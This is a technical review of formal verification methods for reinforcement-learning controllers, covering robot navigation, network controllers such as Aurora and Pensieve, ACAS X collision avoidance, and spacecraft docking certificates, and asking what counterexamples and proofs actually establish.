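As with Pensieve and DeepRM, the checked versions of the PPO and Reinforce policies are deterministic, but the margin helps to estimate how the random originals would behave. For PPO the margin was 4.821. If PPO converts its scores into probabilities in the usual way (the softmax function), the original policy would move forward with a probability of at least:

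1 / (1 + 2·e^(−4.821)) ≈ 98 per cent

So the original would nearly always make the same mistake. For a full cycle, the researchers divided the margin by 12, so each turn needs a probability of only about 43 per cent. At that probability, the chance of 12 turns in a row is about 1 in 26,000. Many of PPO's endless cycles may therefore exist only in the deterministic version.

### Choosing a policy by verification

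Amir and colleagues used the checks to choose between policies whose scores gave no reason to prefer one. They discarded every policy that failed a check. Then they measured how close each remaining policy would go to an obstacle, because an overly cautious robot takes long detours and may never reach a target next to an obstacle. They used a binary search to find the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which the policy could still choose to move forward.

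The two policies that passed all six checks behave very differently, although both were trained with PPO on the same reward. One may move forward when the obstacle is just over 42 cm away, while the other never does so at less than 88 cm. The researchers prefer the first because it takes shorter routes.

Methods that need less computation can distort such a selection. For comparison, the researchers ran a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most favours the wrong action. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision failures that the solver had identified, including 405 of 765 for DDQN and 671 of 761 for Reinforce. The attack alone would make DDQN look much safer than Reinforce, although the two had almost the same number of failures. Each attack began from a single starting point, so a more thorough one might have missed fewer.

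### Copies of Aurora

In a smaller comparison in the whiRL 2.0 paper, Amir and colleagues trained several new copies of Aurora on the same data until their average reward was similar to the original's. They then examined when each copy fails to slow down after high losses, the failure that whiRL had already found.

Some copies failed only if the losses varied enough that the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. In other copies, the absolute size of the ratios mattered. Each of these always slowed down if every ratio was between 1 and some value M, but could fail if ratios slightly above M were allowed.

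Suppose M is 8. A history with ratios between 2 and 5 can cause a failure in a copy of the first type, because 5 is more than twice 2, but not in a copy of the second type. If the ratios are between 10 and 15, only a copy of the second type can fail. An engineer who tested one copy and deployed another could therefore look for the failure among the wrong histories.

The comparison suggests that the reward didn't determine how Aurora should respond to unusual losses. It is weaker evidence than the robot study because the paper doesn't report a copy that always slows down. The paper also doesn't report how many copies there were or how similar their rewards were.

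### Measuring how much of a region fails

A failed check doesn't distinguish between a policy that is wrong at one point and a policy that is wrong almost everywhere. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, wrote that standard measures such as total reward are "not informative enough" about safety. The following year, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the violation rate:

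violation rate = size of the part of the region where the policy violates the requirement / size of the whole region

The tool ProVe first calculates bounds on the network's outputs for the whole region. If the bounds show that the policy meets the requirement everywhere or violates it everywhere, ProVe stops. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the calculation for each part, until it has classified every part or the remaining parts are too small to matter. It then adds up the sizes of the parts where the policy violates the requirement.

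For example, take a policy with one input between 0 and 1 that violates a requirement between 0.30 and 0.35. The first split might show that the policy is safe above 0.5, and the second that it is also safe below 0.25. Further splits narrow the remaining range towards the unsafe interval, and the result approaches 5 per cent.

Measuring this share is harder than finding one counterexample. A faster version of the tool, Counting-ProVe, splits the region s times, keeps one part each time, measures the violations in the last part and multiplies by 2ˢ. The violations are seldom spread evenly, so the result is an estimate with a probabilistic guarantee, and it is unreliable for shares below about 1 per cent. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) estimates the share from sampled inputs instead, because an exact calculation would slow training too much.

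*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) used ProVe to compare policies trained with different random seeds. One task was Jumping World, a grid on which the agent must not move towards an obstacle that its sensors detect. The other was a version of robot navigation with 15 laser readings and continuous speeds. TD3 is another learning algorithm. The last column gives the collision rate when the agent started close to inputs that ProVe had identified as violations.

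| Task and algorithm | Seeds | Success rate | Collisions in ordinary tests | Violation rate | Collisions near violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping World, PPO | 5 | 91–95% | 0% | 0.05–0.09% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Navigation, PPO | 5 | 94–98% | 1–2% | 0.8–2.8% | 17–23% |
| Navigation, TD3 | 4 | 95–98% | 1–2% | 1.0–6.5% | 12–34% |

The policies in each row have similar success rates but different violation rates. With TD3, the policy with the highest violation rate (6.5 per cent) succeeded in 98 per cent of runs and the one with the lowest (1.0 per cent) succeeded in 96 per cent, so choosing by success rate would not have selected the safest policy.

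A violation rate doesn't measure the probability of failure in use. In Jumping World, each policy took about 120,000 actions in tests without a collision. Even if only a tenth of those actions had been responses to random inputs from the region that the tool checked, a violation rate of 0.05 per cent would have produced at least six violations. The policies evidently spend little or no time in the unsafe parts of that region.

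Corsi and colleagues conclude that verification finds violations that random sampling cannot, but their random tests ran the policy from start to finish, so they sampled only the states it reached. If the violation rates are accurate, 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the checked region would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including a violation.

In the same study, the researchers found inputs on which the navigation policy from one seed fails, then started the other four policies near them. Those four collided in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs, compared with 17 to 21 per cent when started near their own violations. All five policies were trained with the same reward, so the reward is very unlikely to require a collision in situations that four of them handle well. In Jumping World, the unsafe areas moved around the grid between updates late in a single training run.

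### Using disagreement as a warning

Since separately trained policies tend to fail in different places, disagreement between them can reveal where they are unreliable, even without a written requirement. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, turned this into a method of selection. For two networks N₁ and N₂ and a region Ψ of inputs, they define the disagreement as the largest distance between the outputs on any input in the region:

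D(N₁, N₂) = max d(N₁(x), N₂(x)), over all x in Ψ

A solver finds this maximum by binary search. Each policy's score is its average disagreement with the others. The method removes the highest-scoring quarter of the policies, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the remaining scores are similar.

They tested it on CartPole with 16 policies, all of which earned high rewards on the short platform used in training. On a much longer platform with a different centre, 11 did poorly and five did well. The method had narrowed the 16 down to three, all among the five that did well. Three policies picked at random would all be good only about 2 per cent of the time. They also report good results on Aurora and on another standard task, in which a car has to get out of a valley.

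The method assumes that policies usually agree only when they are right. This is reasonable for mistakes that arise by chance in training, but with a faulty reward, every policy can learn the same mistake. The method would then keep these policies because they agree, so agreement can't replace a written requirement when the reward is in doubt.

### No general failure rate

More than 99 per cent of the high-scoring policies in the robot study failed at least one of the six checks, but this figure depends heavily on the requirements. Failure rates on the individual checks ranged from 16 per cent (full cycles to the left, among policies with a verdict) to 92 per cent (collisions at the front right). Adding a requirement can raise but not lower the share of policies that fail at least one. A requirement that covers more inputs also gives the solver more chances to find a violation.

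The number of policies also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 780 robot policies come from 156 training runs (52 seeds for each of three algorithms), and the five versions from each run have much in common. All 780 have the same task, reward and network design. Most of the other results come from navigation, simple control tasks and Aurora, and the same few researchers took part in many of the studies. They chose networks small enough to verify and tasks for which they could write clear requirements.

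The effect of network size on violations is unclear. In the 2024 study, the average violation rate in navigation rose from 1.7 per cent for networks with two layers of 32 neurons to 4.6 per cent for networks with six layers of 256, but each average covers only four policies. ProVe's bounds are also less precise for larger networks, which could explain part of the increase if the tool counts some undecided parts as unsafe.

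Task size doesn't reliably predict how often a policy violates its specification either. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimated violation rates for navigation policies with internal memory. The average was about 1 per cent on a 4 × 4 grid, about 13 per cent on an 8 × 8 grid, and less than 1 per cent on a 16 × 16 grid.

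## Which experiments separate a bad reward from a badly learned policy?

Comparing policies with similar scores can show that a high score is possible without violating the requirement, but the policy with the highest possible score might still violate it. To find out whether the reward causes the violation, researchers have to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed. They can calculate the optimal policy to rule out learning mistakes, train for longer, change the reward, or look for behaviour that earns more reward from the same situation. Most published studies that do any of these had another aim, such as improving a controller, so their results need some reinterpretation.

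### Calculating the policy instead of training it

If a problem is small enough, a computer can calculate the optimal policy directly. The designers of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners, did this. (The ACAS Xu networks belong to a version for unmanned aircraft.) The designers modelled the probabilities that two aircraft climb, descend or turn. They assigned a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They assigned a small penalty to an advisory, an instruction to the pilot such as "do not climb", because unnecessary advisories disturb pilots.

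The designers then used dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each action from the values of the states that can follow it. This produced a table that scores every advisory at every point on a grid of positions and speeds. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between nearby grid points and picks the advisory with the best score. No network learned from examples, so unsafe advice can't be a learning fault or a coverage gap. It could still come from the costs, the model of the aircraft, the grid or the requirement.

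Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, compared the table with a requirement that doesn't depend on the costs. For each advisory, they worked out positions and speeds from which following it always avoids a near collision, and proved this with a theorem prover. They assumed that neither aircraft turns, that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed, and that the pilot responds within a set time. They then checked the table's advice at all 648.6 billion grid points.

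With a response time of three seconds, 97.7 per cent of the points were classified as "safe or unresolvable" and the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion, as counterexamples. The 97.7 per cent is not the share of safe advice, because it includes unresolvable points, where no advisory is provably safe, for example because the aircraft are already too close.

A follow-up, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), gives separate counts for about 196 billion points where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", meaning the pilot need not do anything. Again, about 15 billion were counterexamples, and another 10 to 13 billion were unresolvable. The advice was provably safe at the remaining 85 to 87 per cent.

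Most of the counterexamples arose because the requirement was that each advisory be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second and often starts with a mild one, so the follow-up ran a second check that also accepted advisories that a later one could correct. With the same three-second response, the number of counterexamples fell 98 per cent, from 14.95 billion to 278 million, although the table and its costs stayed the same. Some of the remaining counterexamples may also be harmless, because the safety conditions are stricter than necessary.

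At least one counterexample from 2015 exposed a real mistake. In it, one aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second, and another, 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without any advisory, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart. By the time they are within 500 feet horizontally, the climbing aircraft is more than 700 feet above the other.

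But the table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after about 6 seconds, having gained 155 feet. The other aircraft descends to that height after about 21 seconds, when the two are about 240 feet apart horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues report that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, which the developers then began to improve. A larger penalty for collisions would not have corrected that estimate.

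Other counterexamples depend on the assumptions. In one, the pilot responds to "do not climb" by climbing harder for three seconds before obeying. The requirement covers this behaviour because it is possible, but the table weights behaviour by its probability. In another, ACAS X gives no advisory and the aircraft come within 484 feet horizontally and 99.84 feet vertically, about two inches under the 100-foot vertical limit.

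The costs could explain some of the counterexamples, although neither study traces any to them. Suppose a near collision costs 1 and an advisory costs 0.001. An advisory is then worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. Below that, the optimal policy issues no advisory, even where the requirement calls for one, and the fault would lie in the reward. To find such cases, the designers could lower the cost of an advisory, recalculate the table and see which counterexamples disappear. Because the calculation involves no random seeds, any difference would be due to the changed cost.

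Jeannin and colleagues proposed a related change, giving a prohibitive score to any advisory outside the provably safe region. They were still discussing it with the developers and reported no recalculated table.

The effect of the grid is also unknown, because measuring it requires a table calculated on a finer grid and neither study reports one. Both studies checked only the grid points, and interpolation can produce different advice between them. Suppose "climb" scores 3 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 3, and "level off" scores 2 at both. Halfway between the points, the interpolated scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so the system picks "level off", which is not the best choice at either point.

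### Training for longer

Most controllers are trained on problems too large to solve exactly, so a more practical experiment is to continue training with the same reward. If the violation disappears while the return rises, the reward probably didn't cause the violation.

Eliyahu and colleagues suggest using a list of requirements as an acceptance test, so that training ends only when the policy passes. When they tried this, Aurora and Pensieve did all their learning early in training, and Aurora's two failed requirements failed at every check. A reward fault would produce this pattern, because more training doesn't push a policy away from a violation that increases its reward.

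A coverage gap would produce it as well. Suppose an episode contains 400 decisions and the critical situation comes up once in 100,000. Aurora's seven episodes would then have about a 3 per cent chance of including it, and 70 episodes would have about a 24 per cent chance. If the simulator never produces the situation, more training will not help.

The learning algorithm can also get stuck on a mediocre policy that no small adjustment improves, or training may have been too short. Eliyahu and colleagues don't report the return at each check, so a reader can't tell whether the controllers were still improving when training stopped.

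Pass-or-fail verdicts also hide partial progress, because a policy fails the check whether it violates a requirement on 10 per cent of the covered inputs or on 0.1 per cent. If the violation rate falls steadily as the return rises, the reward is probably encouraging the required behaviour and the policy needs more training.

If a policy met the requirement early in training and lost it as the return rose, that would suggest a bad reward, because the violation may have raised the return. In the robot study, some policies lost good behaviour during training, but this happened far more often with DDQN than with PPO under the same reward, so the learning algorithm is a better explanation.

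### Changing the reward or the training situations

A designer who suspects the reward can add a penalty for the violation, retrain and verify again. If the new policy passes, the old reward may still have been correct, because the added penalty can also fix a learning fault.

In the earlier example, a 10-point penalty in one step out of 10,000 lowers the average reward by only 0.001 per step, which is easy to miss among the random variation in training. A 1,000-point penalty would lower it by 0.1. If the agent gains nothing from the violation, complying is optimal under both penalties, but the larger penalty makes the mistake much more noticeable.

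To tell the difference, the designer also has to score the new policy under the old reward.

| Score of the new, compliant policy under the old reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Higher than the old policy's | The old policy was not optimal, so a learning fault or a coverage gap is likely |
| About the same | The old reward hardly distinguished between the two behaviours |
| Lower | The old reward may be at fault, or the new policy may be worse for other reasons |

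A lower score after a policy is forced to comply with a requirement is weak evidence of a reward fault, because forcing compliance can damage the rest of the policy's behaviour. In the CartPole experiment, the average return fell when the researchers modified the policies to prove more about them. The reward already covered the safety requirement, so that drop can't be a sign of a reward fault.

The experiment also needs a control group, because two training runs with the same reward can get different verdicts, so a single retrained policy might pass by luck. The designer should train several policies with each reward, for the same length of time and on the same situations. The designer should also verify the other requirements again, because in the surgical robot study, policies trained to avoid one kind of violation could commit others more often.

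The reverse experiment keeps the reward and changes the situations the policy trains on. Eniser, Lin and colleagues did this in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, on six simulated tasks including a lunar lander and simplified highway driving. They call a state a bug if the policy earns less expected reward from it than it could. This definition follows earlier work on policy testing, including that of Steinmetz and colleagues (2022).

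Checking this definition directly would require knowing the best possible reward. Eniser and colleagues instead compare pairs of states in which one is an easier version of the other, such as the same road with and without an obstacle. Any solution to the harder state also works in the easier one. So if a policy earns 80 with the obstacle and only 60 without it, it could have earned at least 80 in the easier state by driving as if the obstacle were there.

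Because runs involve chance, the test runs the policy N times from each state and reports a bug only if the policy does worse from the easier state in every pair of runs. The paper doesn't give N, which affects the number of false alarms. If N were 5, for example, a policy that does equally well from both states would still be flagged about once in 32 tests.

The researchers tested for bugs 50 times during each training run and started at most half of the later practice runs from the bugs they found. They kept the reward function the same, then compared the number of bugs in policies that earned similar rewards. Compared with ordinary training, this method produced clearly fewer bugs on two tasks, slightly fewer on two, and mixed results on two. High-scoring policies became slightly less common.

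Where the number of bugs fell, too little practice in those states had probably helped cause them. But the improvement may not extend to new states, because the researchers appear to have counted bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the extra starting points. The experiment also couldn't have found a reward fault. By definition, a bug is a state in which the policy earns less reward than it could, so the reward already favours different behaviour there.

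### Comparing the policy with a better one

The same idea can be used to test a formal counterexample. An experimenter can run a compliant policy from the state in which the learned policy violates the requirement, then compare the two returns under the training reward. If the compliant policy gets a higher return, the violation gave the learned policy no advantage in that situation. One such compliant policy is enough, even if it isn't optimal. Proving a reward fault is much harder, because it requires showing that every compliant policy gets a lower return than some policy that violates the requirement.

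*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, by Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, makes a similar comparison for three controllers, although it does not start from formal counterexamples. The controllers are Pensieve; Sage, which controls how fast a computer sends data; and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to ten servers of different speeds.

Their tool, REGUARD, trains a second agent to choose difficult conditions for the controller, such as the network speed at each moment. For a sequence of conditions e, the agent tries to maximise the regret:

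R(e) = J(π*, e) − J(π, e)

J(π, e) is the controller's total score under conditions e, and J(π*, e) is a reference policy's score under the same conditions. Regret is small where every policy does badly, so the search concentrates on avoidable failures. Unlike a verifier, the search can't prove that no worse conditions exist.

In their summary, Hè and colleagues report that the controllers perform 43 to 64 per cent worse than a near-optimal reference. These figures are the averages for Park and Sage in the hardest conditions found. Any conclusion about the reward depends on how the researchers measured performance and what information the reference policy had.

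| Controller | Reference policy | Is the measure the training reward? | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Best sequence of bitrates for the next few chunks, given the actual network speeds | It has the same form | Reported on a logarithmic scale |
| Sage | Best of three standard congestion controllers | Not stated | 64% |
| Park | Best of three simple rules for choosing a server | Probably, since the simulator calculates it | 43% |

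(An appendix gives Park's average as 43 per cent in one place and 33 per cent in another.)

### What the gaps say about Pensieve and Park

For Pensieve, the measure is the simple reward used above to analyse its counterexamples, with the same stall penalty of 4.3. A gap on this measure is a loss of the kind of reward Pensieve learned to maximise.

Part of the gap may be unavoidable, however, because the reference policy knows how fast the next downloads will be. Suppose the network is equally likely to stay fast or slow down. A high bitrate earns 4 points if the network stays fast and loses 20 if it slows down, while a low bitrate earns 0 either way. Without foresight, the best choice is the low bitrate, which earns 0. A policy that knows the future picks the high bitrate only when the network will stay fast, so it earns 2 points on average. This 2-point gap comes from missing information,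 so more training would not close it.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Hè and colleagues compared Pensieve's decisions with those of the reference policy and turned the differences into rules that override Pensieve in risky states. The rules use only what Pensieve itself can observe. One rule limits the bitrate to 0.75 megabits per second when the buffer and several recent network speeds are very low, a recent download was very slow, and the next chunk is large.

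The rules reduced Pensieve's normalised gap by 85 per cent in the hardest conditions (from 633 to 95) and by 19 per cent in ordinary conditions, without retraining or a new reward. If a designer had written these rules as requirements, Pensieve would have violated them, even though complying would have increased its reward. This is good evidence that the reward wasn't at fault in these situations, although the study doesn't report the effect of each rule separately.

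The rules correct the same kind of mistake that Kazak and colleagues found with Verily, where Pensieve picked too high a resolution on a slow network with a nearly empty buffer. In the scenarios from REGUARD, Pensieve chose a higher bitrate than the reference policy in 21 per cent of its decisions, averaging 1.07 megabits per second in those cases compared with 0.31 for the reference. This supports the earlier conclusion that Pensieve failed Verily's slow-network check because of a problem with learning or coverage, but it doesn't help explain Pensieve's excessive caution on fast networks.

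Some of the network conditions were so poor that the size of the gap is hard to interpret. In the largest mismatch, Pensieve chose its highest bitrate at a network speed of 0.001 megabits per second. At that speed, a four-second chunk takes 20 minutes to download at the lowest bitrate and almost five hours at the highest, and the extra stalling would lower the score by about 69,000 points. Few viewers would wait through either download. If Pensieve's training never included such speeds, its choice reflects a gap in training coverage.

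Hè and colleagues also trained Pensieve further on the hardest conditions, but this closed only 12 per cent of the gap. The rules show that much better scores were possible on the same measure. Without that comparison, someone might have blamed the reward for the remaining gap.

Based on the figures in the paper's comparison of methods, extra training closed 47 per cent of the gap for Park and the rules closed 73 per cent, though the text gives 79 per cent for the rules. Under ordinary conditions, the extra training made both controllers slightly worse.

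Park's failure is easier to interpret because its reference policies don't know which jobs will arrive later. Park's score depends on how long jobs remain in the system, so a small job should normally go to an idle fast server. In the hardest conditions, Park sent 76 per cent of all jobs to a server with a speed of 0.2, although at least one fast server was idle 98 per cent of the time. The fastest server, with a speed of 1.1, would finish the same job in less than a fifth of the time.

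Under normal workloads, Park sent only 5.6 per cent of jobs to that slow server. The unusual mix of jobs evidently triggered the mistake, and further training on such mixes reduced it, so the most likely cause is a gap in training coverage. Formally checking a requirement such as "do not send a small job to a slow server while a fast one is idle" would have exposed the problem, but changing the reward would have been the wrong response.

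### When the measure may differ from the training reward

A test of Sage shows why the two policies must be compared under the reward used in training. When the network's capacity suddenly dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut the data it allowed in transit from 261 packets to 11. It took about 9 seconds to get back to half its earlier level. BBR, a standard congestion controller, also cut back but recovered to half its earlier level within 50 milliseconds.

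Hè and colleagues score this behaviour with a formula that gives a weight of 0.60 to the delivery rate, 0.25 to low delay and 0.15 to avoiding losses. They don't say whether Sage was trained on the same formula. If its training reward put much more weight on delay and losses, that reward could have favoured a slow recovery, and the 64 per cent gap would then reflect a difference between the two rewards. Scoring Sage and BBR on the original training reward, under the same network conditions, would show whether Sage's slower recovery earned more reward than BBR's behaviour.

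## What does a successful proof establish?

A verification result still needs interpreting when the verifier finds no violation. One of the two claims this report examines is that proving that a policy meets a requirement establishes little else about the policy's safety. The fairest test of this claim is a proof that covers a whole task from start to finish.

### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, proved that a learned controller steers one spacecraft to another without breaking a speed limit. The target stays at the origin of a flat coordinate system. The controller reads the position (x, y) and velocity (vₓ, vᵧ) of the approaching craft and sets the thrust along each axis, between −1 and 1 newton. The craft has a mass of 12 kg, and its acceleration follows the standard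 linear equations for two objects in nearby orbits:

aₓ = 2n·vᵧ + 3n²·x + Fₓ/12

aᵧ = −2n·vₓ + Fᵧ/12

Here n is the target's orbital rate around the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second. Full thrust along one axis accelerates the craft by 0.083 m/s². Within 11 metres of the target and at permitted speeds, the orbital terms add up to only about 0.0005 m/s², so the thrusters dominate.

The requirement is that the craft must eventually come within 0.35 metres of the target along both axes, and its speed must never exceed 0.2 + 2n·distance, in metres per second. At 11 metres the limit is about 0.22 m/s, which a craft at rest would reach after roughly two and a half seconds of full thrust along one axis.

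The researchers simplified both parts so the solver could handle them. They replaced the circular docking region with a square that fits inside it, and the curved speed limit with slightly stricter linear limits. A proof of the simplified requirement therefore also covers the original.

A proof covers every starting state in its range, whereas simulations test only a sample. A network with two layers of 32 neurons docked in 100 per cent of 4,000 simulated runs but obeyed the speed limit in only 5 per cent. A network with two layers of 64 neurons docked and obeyed the limit in 100 per cent of runs. Even if it had no violations, 4,000 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 1,300 at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

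### How a certificate covers a run of any length

Docking took at least 50 steps on average, and checking a whole run directly would need a copy of the policy for each step. Mandal and colleagues instead trained a second network, V, which assigns a number to every state. V is a Lyapunov barrier certificate if it meets three conditions, for some α greater than β and some ε greater than 0:

- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x
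- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x
- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, where x′ is the next state

V starts at β or less and falls by at least ε at every step until the craft reaches the goal. The craft can't enter an unsafe state before then, because V is at least α in every unsafe state and α is greater than β. If V has a lowest value m, it can't fall forever, so the craft reaches the goal within (β − m)/ε steps.

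For example, suppose a controller halves an object's distance from 0 at each step. The object starts within 11 metres of 0, the goal is to come within 1 metre, and any distance of 12 metres or more is unsafe. Then V(x) = |x| is a certificate with β = 11, α = 12 and ε = 0.5, because halving any distance above 1 reduces it by more than 0.5. The certificate guarantees arrival within 11/0.5 = 22 steps, although an object starting at 11 metres needs only four.

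Each condition covers at most one step. The docking policy has 40 ReLUs and the certificate has 60. Checking the third condition takes one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, or 160 ReLUs in total. Fifty copies of the policy alone would have 2,000 ReLUs.

The researchers trained the policy and the certificate together, then used Marabou to search for a state that breaks a condition. If it found one, they added nearby states to the training data and retrained both networks. They stopped when the search found no such state, so the process produced both a new controller and its proof.

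### What the proof cost

The basic method succeeded once in five attempts when the craft started within 1 metre of the target along each axis. It never succeeded within the 12-hour limit when the craft started further away. Mandal and colleagues then fixed V's value in the goal and in the unsafe region by a simple rule, so the network had less to learn. This extended the range to 3 metres, although only two of five attempts succeeded at that distance.

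Chaining several controllers together extended the range to 11 metres in five stages. The first controller handles starts within 3 metres. The second brings the craft from up to 5 metres away into the region that the first certificate covers, where the first controller takes over. Training and verification together took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage, so the total computation was greater.

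In the original benchmark, the craft starts up to 150 metres from the target. The proof covers a square 22 metres wide, which is less than 1 per cent of the possible starting area.

A proof can easily fall short of the goal, as a companion paper shows. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used k-induction on the same task to prove that after some number of steps, either the craft's distance from the target or its speed has fallen. The proof covers positions within 25 metres and speeds up to 0.2 m/s along each axis. The researchers had to split this region into 71 parts, with k between 1 and 12, and each part took about three minutes on average.

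They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the craft docks. A craft could alternate between 5 metres away at 0.1 m/s and 6 metres away at 0.05 m/s. Its speed falls on the way out and its distance falls on the way back, so it could satisfy the property forever without arriving. The missing step, which they left for future work, is to prove that a craft moving towards the target keeps getting closer.

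The benchmark's original network failed the k-induction check in many regions. In one counterexample, the craft starts about half a metre from the target along each axis and moves away for many steps before turning back. The researchers then trained a new network, which passed the check. They changed the reward so that it measured distance in the same way as the property. They also removed two inputs, made the network smaller and started training closer to the target.

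The original reward was not necessarily faulty. Several things changed at once, and a craft that moves away at first may still dock. The property was an intermediate step in the proof, and it was stricter than the task because it ruled out that initial movement.

### Policies that choose at random

Many policies choose their actions at random, but several of the proofs and counterexamples discussed so far apply only to deterministic versions of them. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) prove an upper limit on the probability that the random policy itself reaches an unsafe state within k steps.

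The method groups similar states into regions. For each region, a solver bounds the network's score for every action. The method converts these bounds into a range of probabilities for each action, such as 0.90 to 0.95 for braking, and splits the region if a range is too wide. It then works out which regions can be reached from each region and calculates the highest probability of failure that the ranges allow.

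The upper limit that a proof places on the probability of a crash tends to rise with the number of steps. Suppose a policy brakes with a probability of at least 0.98 at each step, and any step without braking could cause a crash. Over seven steps, the method could guarantee only that the probability of a crash is at most 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 per cent.

Bacci and Parker tested three tasks and capped each run at three hours. They compared regions of several shapes and sizes, which gave different limits for the same task.

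| Task | Steps covered | Highest limit | Lowest limit | Time for lowest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, narrow range of starts | 20 | 0% | 0% | 1 minute |
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 63% | 0% | 33 minutes |
| Avoid hitting the car in front | 7 | 62% | 3.1% | 152 minutes |
| Keep a pendulum upright | 6 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 69 minutes |

A high limit can therefore result from coarse regions rather than a dangerous policy. In the second row, the limit on the risk of failure was 63 per cent with one choice of regions, while a different choice made it possible to prove that failure was impossible.

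A low limit over a few steps can also be misleading. In the driving task, the car in front travels at 28 m/s. The policy's car starts 3 to 10 metres behind it at 26 to 32 m/s, and can speed up or slow down by 1 m/s². Take the worst combination, a gap of 3 metres and a speed of 32 m/s. If the car brakes from the start, the gap after t seconds is:

3 − 4t + t²/2

This reaches zero after about 0.84 seconds, so no policy can prevent a collision from this start. If the proof covers every combination of these ranges, the 3.1 per cent limit can be correct only if seven steps last less than 0.84 seconds. The proof would then be valid even though a crash was certain shortly after the seventh step.

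### The conditions behind the conclusion

Each of these proofs establishes that a specific network satisfies a specific requirement in a given environment model, from given starting states. Bacci and Parker's proofs also cover only a fixed number of steps. If the real system differs in any of these respects, the conclusion no longer follows, although the system may still behave well.

A proof covers only the network that was verified. The docking proof covers five small ReLU controllers and the rule for switching between them, but not the benchmark's original network, which had 256 neurons per layer and used hyperbolic tangent activations. That doesn't matter if engineers deploy the verified controllers. With Aurora, however, the researchers verified a replacement for the published network, so the proof doesn't transfer to the original. The same problem arises if someone verifies a policy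 and later retrains it or rounds its weights to save memory.

The docking proof assumes that the craft starts at rest, but it also covers any other state with V(x) ≤ β, including some in which the craft is already moving. An onboard computer could calculate V to check whether the proof covers the current state.

The proof for Pensieve covers a narrower set of situations. Amir and colleagues proved its slow-network requirement assuming that each 4-second chunk took between 4 and 15 seconds to download, a range they call realistic. But a chunk encoded at 0.75 megabits per second contains 3 megabits, so a 15-second download means a network speed of 0.2 megabits per second. The proof doesn't cover slower downloads of such chunks, although a wrong choice causes the longest stalls on the slowest networks. Their formula also appears to give all eight past downloads the same duration, which would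 leave out connections whose speed varies.

**The environment model.** The docking model leaves out sensor noise, thruster faults and unexpected forces. A certificate can tolerate some disturbance if V falls by enough at each step. In the halved-distance example, V still falls by at least 0.1 per step under a push of up to 0.4 metres per step, so the object reaches the goal. With a constant outward push of 0.6 metres per step, an object that starts at 11 metres approaches 1.2 metres and never reaches the goal.

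The docking certificate guarantees a much smaller margin, because Mandal and colleagues set ε to 0.0000001. If V changed by 1 for every metre the craft moved, an unexpected shift of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre per step would invalidate the argument. Training aimed for a decrease of 0.0001 at the sampled points, so the actual decrease may be much larger than ε in most states, but the proof guarantees only ε.

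Someone also has to enter the model correctly. Both docking papers print a formula for the craft's position after a time step of length T. Setting T to zero should leave the craft where it is, but the printed formula for x adds 2Fᵧ/(12n), which is about 162 metres at full thrust. The printed term is presumably missing a factor of T, and the published code may well be right. If the code contained the same error, however, the solver would have proved a property of the wrong dynamics.

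A proof usually treats a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. If a network then subtracts 100,000,000, it outputs 0 instead of 1. A proof for exact numbers that the output is always positive would therefore not hold for the running program.

Such large intermediate values are unusual, but small margins cause the same difficulty. In the docking proof β is 1, and single-precision numbers close to 1 are about 0.00000006 to 0.00000012 apart. That is about the size of ε, so a computer using single precision could not reliably tell whether V had fallen by the required amount. The solver also rounds, and could misjudge a margin this small. Marabou can now issue certificates for its UNSAT answers, which help with errors in the solver but can't correct rounding in the deployed policy.

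### Proofs about situations that never occur

A requirement of the form "if A happens, do B" holds automatically if A never happens, and a proof of it is then called vacuous. For example, Aurora's sending ratio can't be less than 1, because no more packets arrive than were sent. Suppose an engineer writes the requirement "if the sending ratio is below 1, raise the rate", and the environment model correctly limits the ratio to 1 or more. Every network passes, including one that always lowers the rate, and the solver returns UNSAT as it would for a meaningful proof.

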